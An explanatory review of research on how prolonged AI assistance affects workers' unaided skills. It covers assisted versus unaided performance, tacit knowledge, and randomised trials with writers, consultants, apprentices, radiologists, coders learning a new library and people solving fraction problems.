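# Skill erosion after prolonged AI assistance: who gains, who loses ability, and the role of tacit knowledge

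## What tacit knowledge is, and two ways to measure a worker's skill

Skill erosion is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and it predates artificial intelligence. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, published a study of accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system without AI for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

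AI assistants, which are programs that draft documents, write code, suggest replies to customers or mark suspicious spots on medical images, often help the least skilled workers most. This narrows the productivity gap, the difference in output between more and less skilled workers on the same task. But a tool can raise a less skilled worker's output while leaving the worker no more able than before, or even less able, so ability has to be measured separately from output.

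### Assisted and unaided performance

Assisted performance is how well a person works while using the AI, and unaided performance is how well the same person works once the AI is taken away. Baseline skill is a worker's measured ability before getting the AI. Researchers often lack that measurement and use years of experience or education instead. These are rough substitutes, since some people with ten years of experience are mediocre and some newcomers are very good.

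Suppose an insurance firm gives some of its claims assessors an AI assistant in January. The firm tests all its assessors on sample claims, scored out of 100, in January and again in July. The figures are invented.

| Assessor | Unaided, January | With AI, January | With AI, July | Unaided, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, has the AI | 80 | 86 | 88 | 74 |
| Beginner, has the AI | 50 | 74 | 78 | 53 |
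| Experienced, no AI | 80 | – | – | 81 |
| Beginner, no AI | 50 | – | – | 65 |

The experienced assessor's unaided score has dropped by 6 points, while their assisted score has risen by 2. A manager who looks only at finished claims would miss the drop, because both AI users do better in July than in January, and the gap between them has narrowed from 30 points when they worked alone to 10.

Aysa Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses the distinction in symbols. Y is the immediate output, such as an assessed claim or written code. K₀ is unaided ability at the start, K₁ is unaided ability after a period of AI use, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀ is the change. For the experienced assessor, Y rises and ΔK is −6. AI companies now have records of millions of conversations with their assistants, which cover Y but not ΔK.

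Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a person can do during practice, from learning, which is the change that lasts after a delay and under different conditions. This gives them reason to expect that how well a worker does with an assistant will differ from how well they do without it. Practice that feels hard often teaches more. Recalling the rule, noticing the mistake and repairing it build the skill, and workers lose that practice when an assistant does these things by default. People who work this way are "basically borrowing skills from the AI", the information scientist Kevin Crowston told Scientific American. Skill loss is not inevitable, though, because an assistant can also explain a concept or criticise a draft that the worker wrote. In the randomised experiments that Fan reviews, the effect on unaided ability ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive.

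The difference between a worker's scores with and without AI measures the tool's contribution, not how much skill the worker has lost. In July the beginner scores 78 with AI and 53 without it, a difference of 25 points, but the difference was already 24 in January. Fan ran into this problem with real data on 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they could not. The assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so we can't attribute the gap to AI.

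### Skill erosion and missed skill formation

Of the two assessors who have the AI, the experienced one has lost skill, which is skill erosion. The beginner has gained 3 points, but a colleague who started at the same level and worked without the AI has gained 15. That 12-point shortfall is missed skill formation, the failure to acquire an ability because the AI did the work that would have taught it.

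Medical educators call the same pair deskilling and never-skilling. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, argue that deskilling is easier to detect, because a doctor does worse on an assessment they once did well on, while a doctor who never learned the skill shows no decline. They know of no direct evidence yet of never-skilling among medical trainees. They also describe mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up the AI's mistakes and believes they are correct.

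Researchers can detect erosion by comparing workers with their own past unaided scores. To detect missed formation, they need to compare workers who used AI with similar workers who had no AI over the same period, because a before-and-after test of the beginner in the table would show progress.

A study in Poland compared endoscopists' performance with their own past performance. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before an AI detection system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the system. Other things also change over time, which weakens such a comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists three objections to the study: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, only nineteen doctors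 took part, and the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a short coding task that involved an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learnt, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users had learnt less from the same task, so the gap could appear without anyone losing a skill.

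Those engineers were professionals, but they were beginners with that library. Fan notes more generally that a person is experienced or still learning in a given skill at a given time, so the same worker can lose existing skills in one part of the job and fail to develop new ones in another. Not every missing skill is harmful. Surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became standard never learnt to operate without it and, as Tsim and colleagues note, do not need to. A missing skill matters when people must still sometimes do the task alone or judge whether the AI has done it properly.

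### Tacit and codified knowledge

Practice matters partly because manuals contain only some of what a good worker knows. Codified knowledge is written down in rules, manuals or texts. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, and they usually learn it by practice or from an expert. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell".

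In an example from Polanyi (1962), *Tacit Knowing*, a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may be entirely wrong about how she does it. He explained that she relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride, and that her performance breaks down if she attends to the acts themselves. An observer could film her and list the movements. The list would help in training, but a learner would still have to discover how to combine them.

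Medical diagnosis also depends on tacit knowledge. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi thought that knowledge was useless to a student who had not learnt to apply it at the bedside. A teacher can point to a patient and name the disease, but the student has to work out what the teacher is seeing, and keeps getting better at it over years of cases. *Borrowed expertise*, an essay from the Brookings think tank, gives more recent examples, such as the radiologist who feels that something is wrong with an image before locating the lesion. The essay attributes this ability to working through cases unaided, getting some wrong and being corrected, none of which is visible in the finished work. A firm that judges juniors by that work would therefore not notice if they stopped making the effort.

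Tacit knowledge can become codified. Engineers at Matsushita Electric, a Japanese manufacturer, could not get their prototype bread-making machines to make dough with the right texture, so several of them apprenticed themselves to a master baker, according to a strategy+business review of a book by Nonaka and Takeuchi. They noticed a special twisting motion in his kneading and built it into the machine.

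Economists would call that machine a substitute for the baker's kneading. A tool substitutes for a skill if it makes the skill less needed, and complements a skill if it makes the skill more valuable. The same tool can do both. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) gives the example of a building site. Cranes and excavators have replaced much of the digging and lifting, and a given job takes many fewer workers than it did fifty years ago. But the machines need operators, whose judgement is worth more than it was because a worker can do far more good or harm in a day with a front-end loader than with a shovel. Someone who can handle a shovel but not an excavator will generally see wages fall.

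Autor made a similar argument about computers. Programmers could write software only for tasks whose steps they could spell out, so computers took over codified work such as bookkeeping and raised the value of the tacit work that remained. Economists still disagree about whether AI that learns from human examples also replaces tacit knowledge or depends on it. The answer affects how much skill erosion harms workers, because losing a skill may do little harm if AI has made it redundant but a lot if AI has made it more valuable.

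### Randomised trials, control groups and standard deviations

Workers who choose to use AI differ from those who do not. They may be keener, more able or under more pressure, so simply comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of those differences. A randomised trial assigns the AI by chance, and the people who do not get it form the control group. If the trial is large enough, the groups start out alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, measured or not, so a later difference too big to be luck comes from the tool.

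Autor (2025) and colleagues at MIT and Google registered a plan that illustrates the method in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. A computer assigns about two-thirds of the lawyers to an AI drafting tool, with training, and the rest to their usual way of working. Both groups draft and critique patent texts soon after joining and again three months later. Expert raters score the work from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and technical accuracy, without knowing which lawyers had the AI, so that their opinions of AI don't affect the scores. Of the 133 lawyers who took part, 91 completed everything, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Dropouts on that scale can make the groups less comparable if different sorts of people leave each one.

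Rubric scores, quiz percentages and exam marks come in different units, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is a measure of how spread out the scores are, and the effect of the AI in SDs is

(average of the AI group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation.

In the coding trial, the AI group scored 17 points lower than the control group. Fan gives the effect as 0.738 SD, which implies a standard deviation of about 23 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the median AI user would score below about 77% of the control group. In the patent trial, access to the AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 SD after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90. On the same assumption, the median draft in the AI group would be better than about 63% of control drafts at 10 days and 65% at 90. Nordqvist warns against reading these SD figures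 as percentage improvements. The lawyers also wrote these drafts with the AI, so the figures measure assisted performance, not what the lawyers could do without it.

Random assignment determines who has the AI tool, but not how they use it. Some people delegate, which means handing part of a task to the AI, and others ask it to explain things. In several of the experiments in Fan's review, participants who delegated more did worse without the AI. But they chose to delegate, and may have been weaker or less motivated from the start.

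### What an ideal study would need

An ideal study would begin by testing every worker's unaided skill, so that nobody had to guess it from job titles. It would then give the AI to a random half of the workers at each level of skill. Both halves would do their ordinary jobs for months, since erosion comes from lack of practice and a single afternoon leaves no time for it. At the end everyone would take an unaided test again. The effect of the AI on skill is the change in the AI group minus the change in the control group, which for the assessors in the table gives

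- experienced: (74 − 80) − (81 − 80) = −7
- beginner: (53 − 50) − (65 − 50) = −12

The subtraction matters even for the experienced assessor. People tend to do a little better on a test the second time, so a before-and-after comparison alone would understate the loss.

Fan would also require another test after a delay, new kinds of problem to see whether the skill carries over, and a record of how each person used the AI. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, which implies thousands of participants. The patent trial randomizes access to the AI and includes three months of everyday use, but Autor's plan sorts lawyers into junior and expert instead of measuring their skill beforehand, and the first tests come when the AI group already has the tool. Any study that runs for months must deal with dropouts, control workers who use other AI on their own, and an AI model that changes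 mid-study.

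## Randomised experiments with the AI switched on

Most randomised trials of AI at work stop before the last step of that ideal study. Researchers give an AI to some people but not others, then compare the two groups' work while the first group still has the tool. A typical session lasts an hour or two. These trials measure assisted performance, and if the researchers also know how skilled each person was beforehand, they can tell whether weaker or stronger workers gain more.

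### Writers and consultants in 2023

In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Each participant did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone did the first task unaided. Half then signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second task, while the control group signed up for an unrelated text editor so that both groups made the same effort. Experienced professionals graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

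The control group took 27 minutes on average to complete the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, and its grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. In the ChatGPT group, people with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points, while those with high grades kept their grades, and both saved about ten minutes. First-task grades predicted second-task grades less well in the ChatGPT group (correlation 0.14) than in the control group (0.41).

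Soon afterwards, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a larger experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The consultants first did a task unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in how to write instructions for it. About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks on launching a new shoe, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled such work well. Graders' scores averaged 4.38 out of 10 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and training. The AI users also finished more of the tasks and worked about a quarter faster. AI users who had scored in the lower half on the first task improved more than those in the upper half, though both groups improved.

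The other half of the consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but a careful reading of the interview notes revealed details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong. This was a single case, designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so it doesn't show how often consultants meet such problems. It does show that skilled people with money and promotion at stake can accept a plausible wrong answer on familiar work.

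### How copying narrows a gap

Suppose an AI working alone would score 6 out of 10 on a task. A worker who would score 3 unaided copies its answer and gets 6, while a worker who would score 7 gains nothing from it. The gap between them falls from 4 points to 1, even though neither has learnt anything.

If workers can tell which answer is better, and always hand in that one, a worker with unaided score *s* and an AI with score *a* produce

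assisted score = the larger of *s* and *a*

so the gain is *a* − *s* for anyone below the AI's level and zero for anyone above it. The lower the unaided score, the bigger the gain, simply by subtraction.

| AI's own score | Worker who scores 3 unaided | Worker who scores 7 unaided | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Stronger workers can also lose. If a worker who would score 7 alone copies an AI answer worth 6, out of haste or misplaced trust, the gap with weaker workers disappears partly because the stronger worker's result has fallen. This may have happened in Choi and Schwarcz's experiment on law school exams. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that the weakest students in it gained a great deal from AI, while the better students' results fell.

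Noy and Zhang's writers behaved much like the workers in the table. A third of the ChatGPT group reported handing in ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and longer editing was not associated with a better grade. Graders also marked raw ChatGPT output, and the people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw output. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) call this "passive pasting" and regard it as a sign of automation rather than learning. For the strongest writers the benefit was the time saved, which still matters to an employer.

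### Education in Argentina and apprentices in Germany

The consultants and writers all had degrees. In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested a much more varied group of 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. They counted people as less educated if they had finished school but completed less than half of a further course of study, and as more educated if they had completed more than half. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss and a short report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to work out what was going wrong in a business, such as a cafeteria, and reply with a solution. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had access to the report.

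Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated. The assistant raised scores by 1.242 SD among the less educated and 0.834 SD among the more educated, which closed three-quarters of the gap. The remaining 0.139 SD could be due to chance. Less educated participants with the AI scored well above more educated participants without it. About 13% of the control group probably broke the rules by using another AI, so the tool's true effect may be larger.

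Copying explains much of this result as well. Among the participants who used the assistant, 64% pasted its text in full, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. The more educated were more likely to mix its text with their own, and they gave it more detailed instructions. Both groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with about 60% of the task, but the more educated got slightly more out of the assistant.

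Immediately after the task, the researchers took the assistant away. Participants told their boss, who had not yet read the email, what the root cause of the problem was, and then answered two multiple-choice questions about the material. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than the less educated control group. For the more educated, the difference was 0.071 SD, which could be due to chance. Among AI users, the more educated scored 0.200 SD higher than the less educated, a smaller gap than the 0.300 SD in the control group. This gap had almost closed while participants had the assistant, but it reopened within minutes of its removal.

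This result is mild and rather reassuring, but the test was limited. The questions covered the problem that participants had just handed in, and the whole gain came from the open question about the root cause, which someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could answer from memory. Cruces and colleagues avoid the word "learning" because nobody had to solve a new problem unaided.

How people worked with the AI seems to affect how well they did without it. Among those who asked it for a lot of help, people who spent longer than average on the task and people who hurried scored about the same with the tool. Without it, the slower group scored 0.732 SD above people who had spent little time and asked for little help, while the faster group scored only 0.065 SD above them. The difference remains after adjusting for education, age and work experience, but participants set their own pace, and the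 slower ones may have been more conscientious to begin with.

*Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Economists often overlook workers with vocational training. After a baseline task, each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two that deliberately went beyond it, into the work of software or network engineers. Half had ChatGPT, and the other half had no internet, as in their exams. The trial's registration, *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025), lists GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the models and sets a limit of twenty minutes for each of the three tasks.

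ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. On the two tasks beyond the curriculum, the gain was 26 to 31 points, partly because some apprentices submitted an answer when they might otherwise have left the page blank. After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without ChatGPT. Those who had used it for the task did no worse than the others, and on several tasks they did better. Like the Argentine questions, these four came immediately after the task and covered the work just done.

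Brosch and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger on the tasks that apprentices without AI did worst on. Because this compares tasks, it doesn't show that weaker apprentices caught up with stronger ones. Gains did not differ systematically with schooling before the apprenticeship. Apprentices whose self-rated skill at using AI was above the median generally gained more, so the tool may have created a new gap between them and the rest.

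### Ceilings, percentages and luck

Copying narrows a real gap in output, but a gap can also seem to narrow because of a ceiling effect in how researchers measure it. Suppose the AI adds 4 points to everybody's work on a 10-point scale. A worker on 3 rises to 7, but a worker on 8 can rise only to 10. The measured gap falls from 5 points to 3 although the tool helped both equally. In the Argentine experiment, about 13% of the less educated AI users and 21% of the more educated scored close to the maximum. The scale may therefore have slightly understated the more educated users' gains, but most participants had room to do better, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain why the gap shrank by three-quarters.

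Percentages can mislead too. A worker whose score rises from 2 to 4 improves by 100% and one whose score rises from 6 to 9 improves by 50%, yet the gap between them grows from 4 points to 5. Cruces and colleagues put the consultants' improvement at about 43% in the lower half and 17% in the upper half. The upper half would have gained more points only if it had started out more than two and a half times as high as the lower half (43 ÷ 17 is about 2.5), which is hard to believe at a firm that hires about one applicant in a hundred.

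Luck is a more serious problem for those figures. A score on one task depends on skill, but also on whether the person is having a good day, how well the topic suits them and how strict the grader is. People who score lowest on a first test have, on average, had unusually bad luck, so as a group they do better the next time, while those who score highest do worse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

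Regression to the mean was large in Noy and Zhang's control group. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41, so a person whose first grade was one SD below average would on average get a second grade only about 0.41 SD below, making up 0.59 SD without any AI. A similar person in the ChatGPT group would end up about 0.14 SD below that group's average. A naive before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole gain, from 1 SD below average to 0.14, to ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang instead make the fair comparison, between 0.41 and 0.14, so their finding stands.

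The figures of 43% and 17% compare the consultants' scores with GPT-4 to their own earlier scores, so part of the difference between the halves must be regression to the mean. The two tasks also differed, as the first was about drinks and the second about shoes. The average benefit of GPT-4 on the shoe tasks is reliable because it comes from a comparison with the control group, but how much more the weaker consultants gained is less certain. Final scores were more spread out among consultants with GPT-4 (SD 0.61 points, or 0.52 for those who also had training) than among those without it (0.45). Even if those who did badly at first caught up with those who did well, the group's scores did not become more alike.

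The problem gets worse when researchers use the same unaided score to measure baseline skill and to calculate the gain. An unluckily low score then makes a person look both less skilled and more improved. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), children told stories with and without an AI system, and the quality of a child's unaided story had a correlation of −0.73 with the gain. The best third did worse with the AI, even though they averaged about 3.8 out of 5 unaided and so had room to improve. But the unaided story also served as the baseline, and by the paper's own account, its checks cannot fully rule out regression to the mean.

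*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) uses data on 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Martin calculated each radiologist's baseline accuracy for a given patient from all the other patients, so that a chance error on one X-ray could not both lower the baseline and inflate the measured gain. Accuracy rose by only 0.52 percentage points on average with the AI. Radiologists whose baseline accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.34 points less, and a relation at least that strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time if there were no real one. So the less accurate radiologists probably did gain more, but the evidence is weaker than in many studies that used the same score for both baseline and gain.

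Martin then accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally well calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained clearly more. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more; to use advice well, people need to know when their own judgement is better.

### When the stronger gain more

The copying rule depends on workers being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which is often the hard part of running a business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 Kenyan small-business owners for five months, far longer than the other experiments here, and gave a random selection of them an assistant that used GPT-4 to offer advice. They detected no average effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses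 had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better, though the second figure is less certain.

The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. Suppose the AI makes four suggestions, two that would each add 10 dollars to monthly profit and two that would each cut it by 15. An owner who can pick out the good ones gains 20 dollars, and an owner who follows all four loses 10. The consultants in the brand case had a similar problem, except that their bad advice came as one convincing answer.

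The AI can also change which work is left for people. *From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, describes an experiment at a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. An automated voice system, of a kind older than ChatGPT, made the first calls from a script and identified who was interested. Human agents then took over. The Fox School of Business, in its summary *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, reports that the experiment covered 40 agents and 3,144 calls. The agents with AI answered 2.33 times as many questions that their training had not covered, and they sold almost twice as many cards.

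Much of the benefit went to the skilled agents, who used the extra conversations to work out new scripts and whose morale rose. The weaker agents lost the easy part of the job and spent the day with serious customers who asked difficult questions. They told interviewers they felt nervous and demoralised. The AI did not supply answers they could copy. The experiment had only 40 people, so dividing them by skill left few in each group. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could apply wherever an AI handles routine cases and passes the rest to people.

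Two more results go against the idea that AI always helps weaker performers most. According to Cruces and colleagues, Roldan's 2024 experiment at a university debating competition found larger gains for the more able debaters. In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) encouraged some members of a representative sample of working-age people in Britain to use ChatGPT and discouraged others. Performance on their tasks without AI did not differ by education, so AI had no education gap to close.

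Still, weaker workers gain more in most of the experiments. Cruces and colleagues also cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains among the less experienced. Customer support records show the same pattern. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that novices tend to gain most on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. They classify more than 70% of the experimental studies as dealing with simple, well-defined tasks, so the typical result partly reflects the kind of task that researchers find convenient to set.

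### Stronger models since 2023

Noy and Zhang used GPT-3.5, and much better models have since replaced it. In the table of copied answers, a worker who scores 7 alone gains nothing from an AI that scores 6, but gains 2 points from one that scores 9. We would therefore expect better models to improve the quality of stronger workers' output as well as their speed. The best writers only kept their grades with GPT-3.5, while the more educated Argentines gained 0.834 SD with GPT-4.1. The people and tasks were also different, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the model, but the difference is in the expected direction.

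The fall from 84.5% to 60% in the brand case was measured with the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new release may bring any given task within an AI's reach, so their case is not a reliable measure of what current models get wrong. People may still accept fluent mistakes on the tasks that current models fail at, and this may be harder to guard against as those tasks become rarer.

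Even when an AI is better than everyone at a task, some people instruct it better than others. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) treats this as a separate skill, which consists of writing precise requests and checking the answers, and argues that it determines how much employees gain from the AI. Training also helps, as it did for the consultants on the shoe tasks, although the trained consultants did worst on the brand case.

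People also differ in how well they do the parts of their work that AI doesn't take over. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) use a model to show that inequality often falls at first as the technology improves and then rises. Suppose Ana scores 3 at writing and 8 at negotiating, while Ben scores 7 and 5, so Ben leads by 12 points to 11. An AI that writes at level 4 helps only Ana, and both now score 12. An AI that writes at level 9 does the writing for both of them. Ana then scores 17 and Ben 14, a wider gap than at the start, because they now differ only in negotiating.

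If Ana had been weaker at both tasks, the AI would have narrowed the gap without closing it. So whether AI narrows the gap between workers depends on whether people who are good at the tasks it takes over also tend to be good at the tasks it leaves to workers, which an experiment with a single task can't measure.

### The worker and the tool in one score

With an AI that scores 9, both workers in the table hand in work worth 9, though their unaided scores are still 3 and 7. If the stronger worker's unaided score later fell to 5, the assisted scores would not show it, as with the insurance assessors. Noy and Zhang went further than most by also grading ChatGPT's output on its own, which showed how little the writers added. But this comparison measures what the writers contributed on one afternoon, not their ability.

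The tasks in these trials left out much of what makes a worker good. Each of Noy and Zhang's tasks could fit into a short prompt and required no knowledge of a particular firm or customer, and the Argentine task came with everything participants needed to solve it. Tacit knowledge of how a client thinks, or of what went wrong last time, could hardly help. When Noy and Zhang later surveyed their participants, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked that sort of specific knowledge. An experienced person's advantage might shrink less than it did in these trials on work where such knowledge matters more.

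Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments in which everyone does the same task reveal little about inequality between jobs, because people do different work outside the experiment. Access to AI is also unequal outside the experiments. In the trials, researchers set up the tool and often explained how to use it, while early adopters at work are disproportionately men and people confident with technology.

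Two months after their experiment, Noy and Zhang found a lasting difference in ChatGPT use, with 42% of the former ChatGPT group having used it at work in the past week, against 27% of the former control group. The follow-up surveys included no new writing task, so they don't show whether the people who kept using ChatGPT could still write as well without it.

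## Short experiments that take the AI away

Researchers have run a fair number of experiments that switch the AI off and give everyone the same test to see what people can do without it. Most fit the AI help and the test into an hour or two.

### Consultants as data scientists

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a trial at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The paper has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to Neely (2026) in *The skill was in the tool, not the person*. The researchers randomised 986 consultants and gave them data science tasks that the firm would normally pass to a specialist. Most of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. The results are based on the 487 who handed in their work.

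Half of the consultants received GPT-4 and about twenty minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The control group had equally long training in common data science resources, such as the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Each consultant then did two of three 90-minute tasks, which were to clean up two datasets with Python code, to judge statistical advice and the output of predictive models, and to build a model that predicted football results. The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could explain them but would give a wrong answer without human help, so pasting in its first reply, as many of Noy and Zhang's writers did, would not have worked.

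The ChatGPT users scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 on prediction. An earlier draft, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, compares both groups with 44 of the firm's data scientists, who did the tasks without AI. On coding, the control group scored 63 points below the data scientists, and the ChatGPT users scored 14 points below them.

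Afterwards everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues therefore compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it.

The consultants who had used AI did no better or worse on the test than the control group, so this is not skill erosion. It would count as missed skill formation only if the control group had learnt something from the tasks, and there is some reason to doubt that. BCG (2024), the firm's own account of the trial, reports that all participants were asked a question about coding syntax, and those who had done the coding task scored the same as those who had not. Nobody had told them that they would be tested. The result still matters to managers, because a consultant could produce near-specialist work with the tool and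 know no more than a colleague whose work had been far worse.

The ChatGPT users were also worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, even though they had just spent up to three hours on tasks it got wrong.

With AI assistance, consultants who could already code gained 16 points on the statistics task, slightly less than average, and 27 points on the prediction task, well above average. The result on the unaided questions is an average over all the consultants, so it doesn't show whether those who could code retained more.

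### Developers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that people who used an AI assistant to code with an unfamiliar library learned less about it than a control group, averaging 50% on a quiz against 67%. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write a timer that ticked while other code ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, could write correct code for both tasks on request. The quiz afterwards tested whether people understood the ideas behind the library, could read code that used it and could find mistakes in such code.

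The AI users learned less and saved very little time. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, according to Anthropic, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, all the AI users completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes. People without AI had met more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, which is presumably how they learnt to spot them. This gap matters because people need that skill to check code that an AI has written.

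Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code and pasted that in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
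| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people who relied on the assistant for code or repairs averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve averaged about 69%, slightly more than the control group. So half of the AI users seem to have learnt as much as the control group, and all of the average loss came from the other half.

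This is weak evidence for asking questions instead of delegating, because the groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them. Someone who asks the assistant to fix the same code ten times is probably struggling already. Comparing all AI users with the control group avoids this problem, but the 17-point difference, measured in only 52 people, may overstate the usual effect. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of coding studies that found higher output during AI use and no significant effect on learning.

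The control group did better on the quiz at every level of coding experience. But only four participants had three years' experience or less, which is too few to tell whether beginners lose more than veterans.

Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with tools that finish the code by themselves, because people using a chat assistant at least had to reread the task to work out what to ask. Their participants also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible. These conditions favour delegation, but they are not unusual at work.

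### Fractions and reading

Unlike Trio, which was new to everybody, fractions are a skill most adults learnt at school. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few minutes of AI help would affect an old skill like this, using three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online.

In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could press a button to skip a problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers and wrong answers had no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as giving up.

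| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is too big. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems because they thought these people could not do fractions, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 with AI, which left more of the weakest participants in the AI group.

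Liu and colleagues noticed this and repeated the trial, adding three easy problems at the start that everyone did alone and that determined who stayed in. The gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the median AI user would do worse than about 58% of the control group. The effect is small, but it came from roughly ten minutes of help and would rarely arise by chance.

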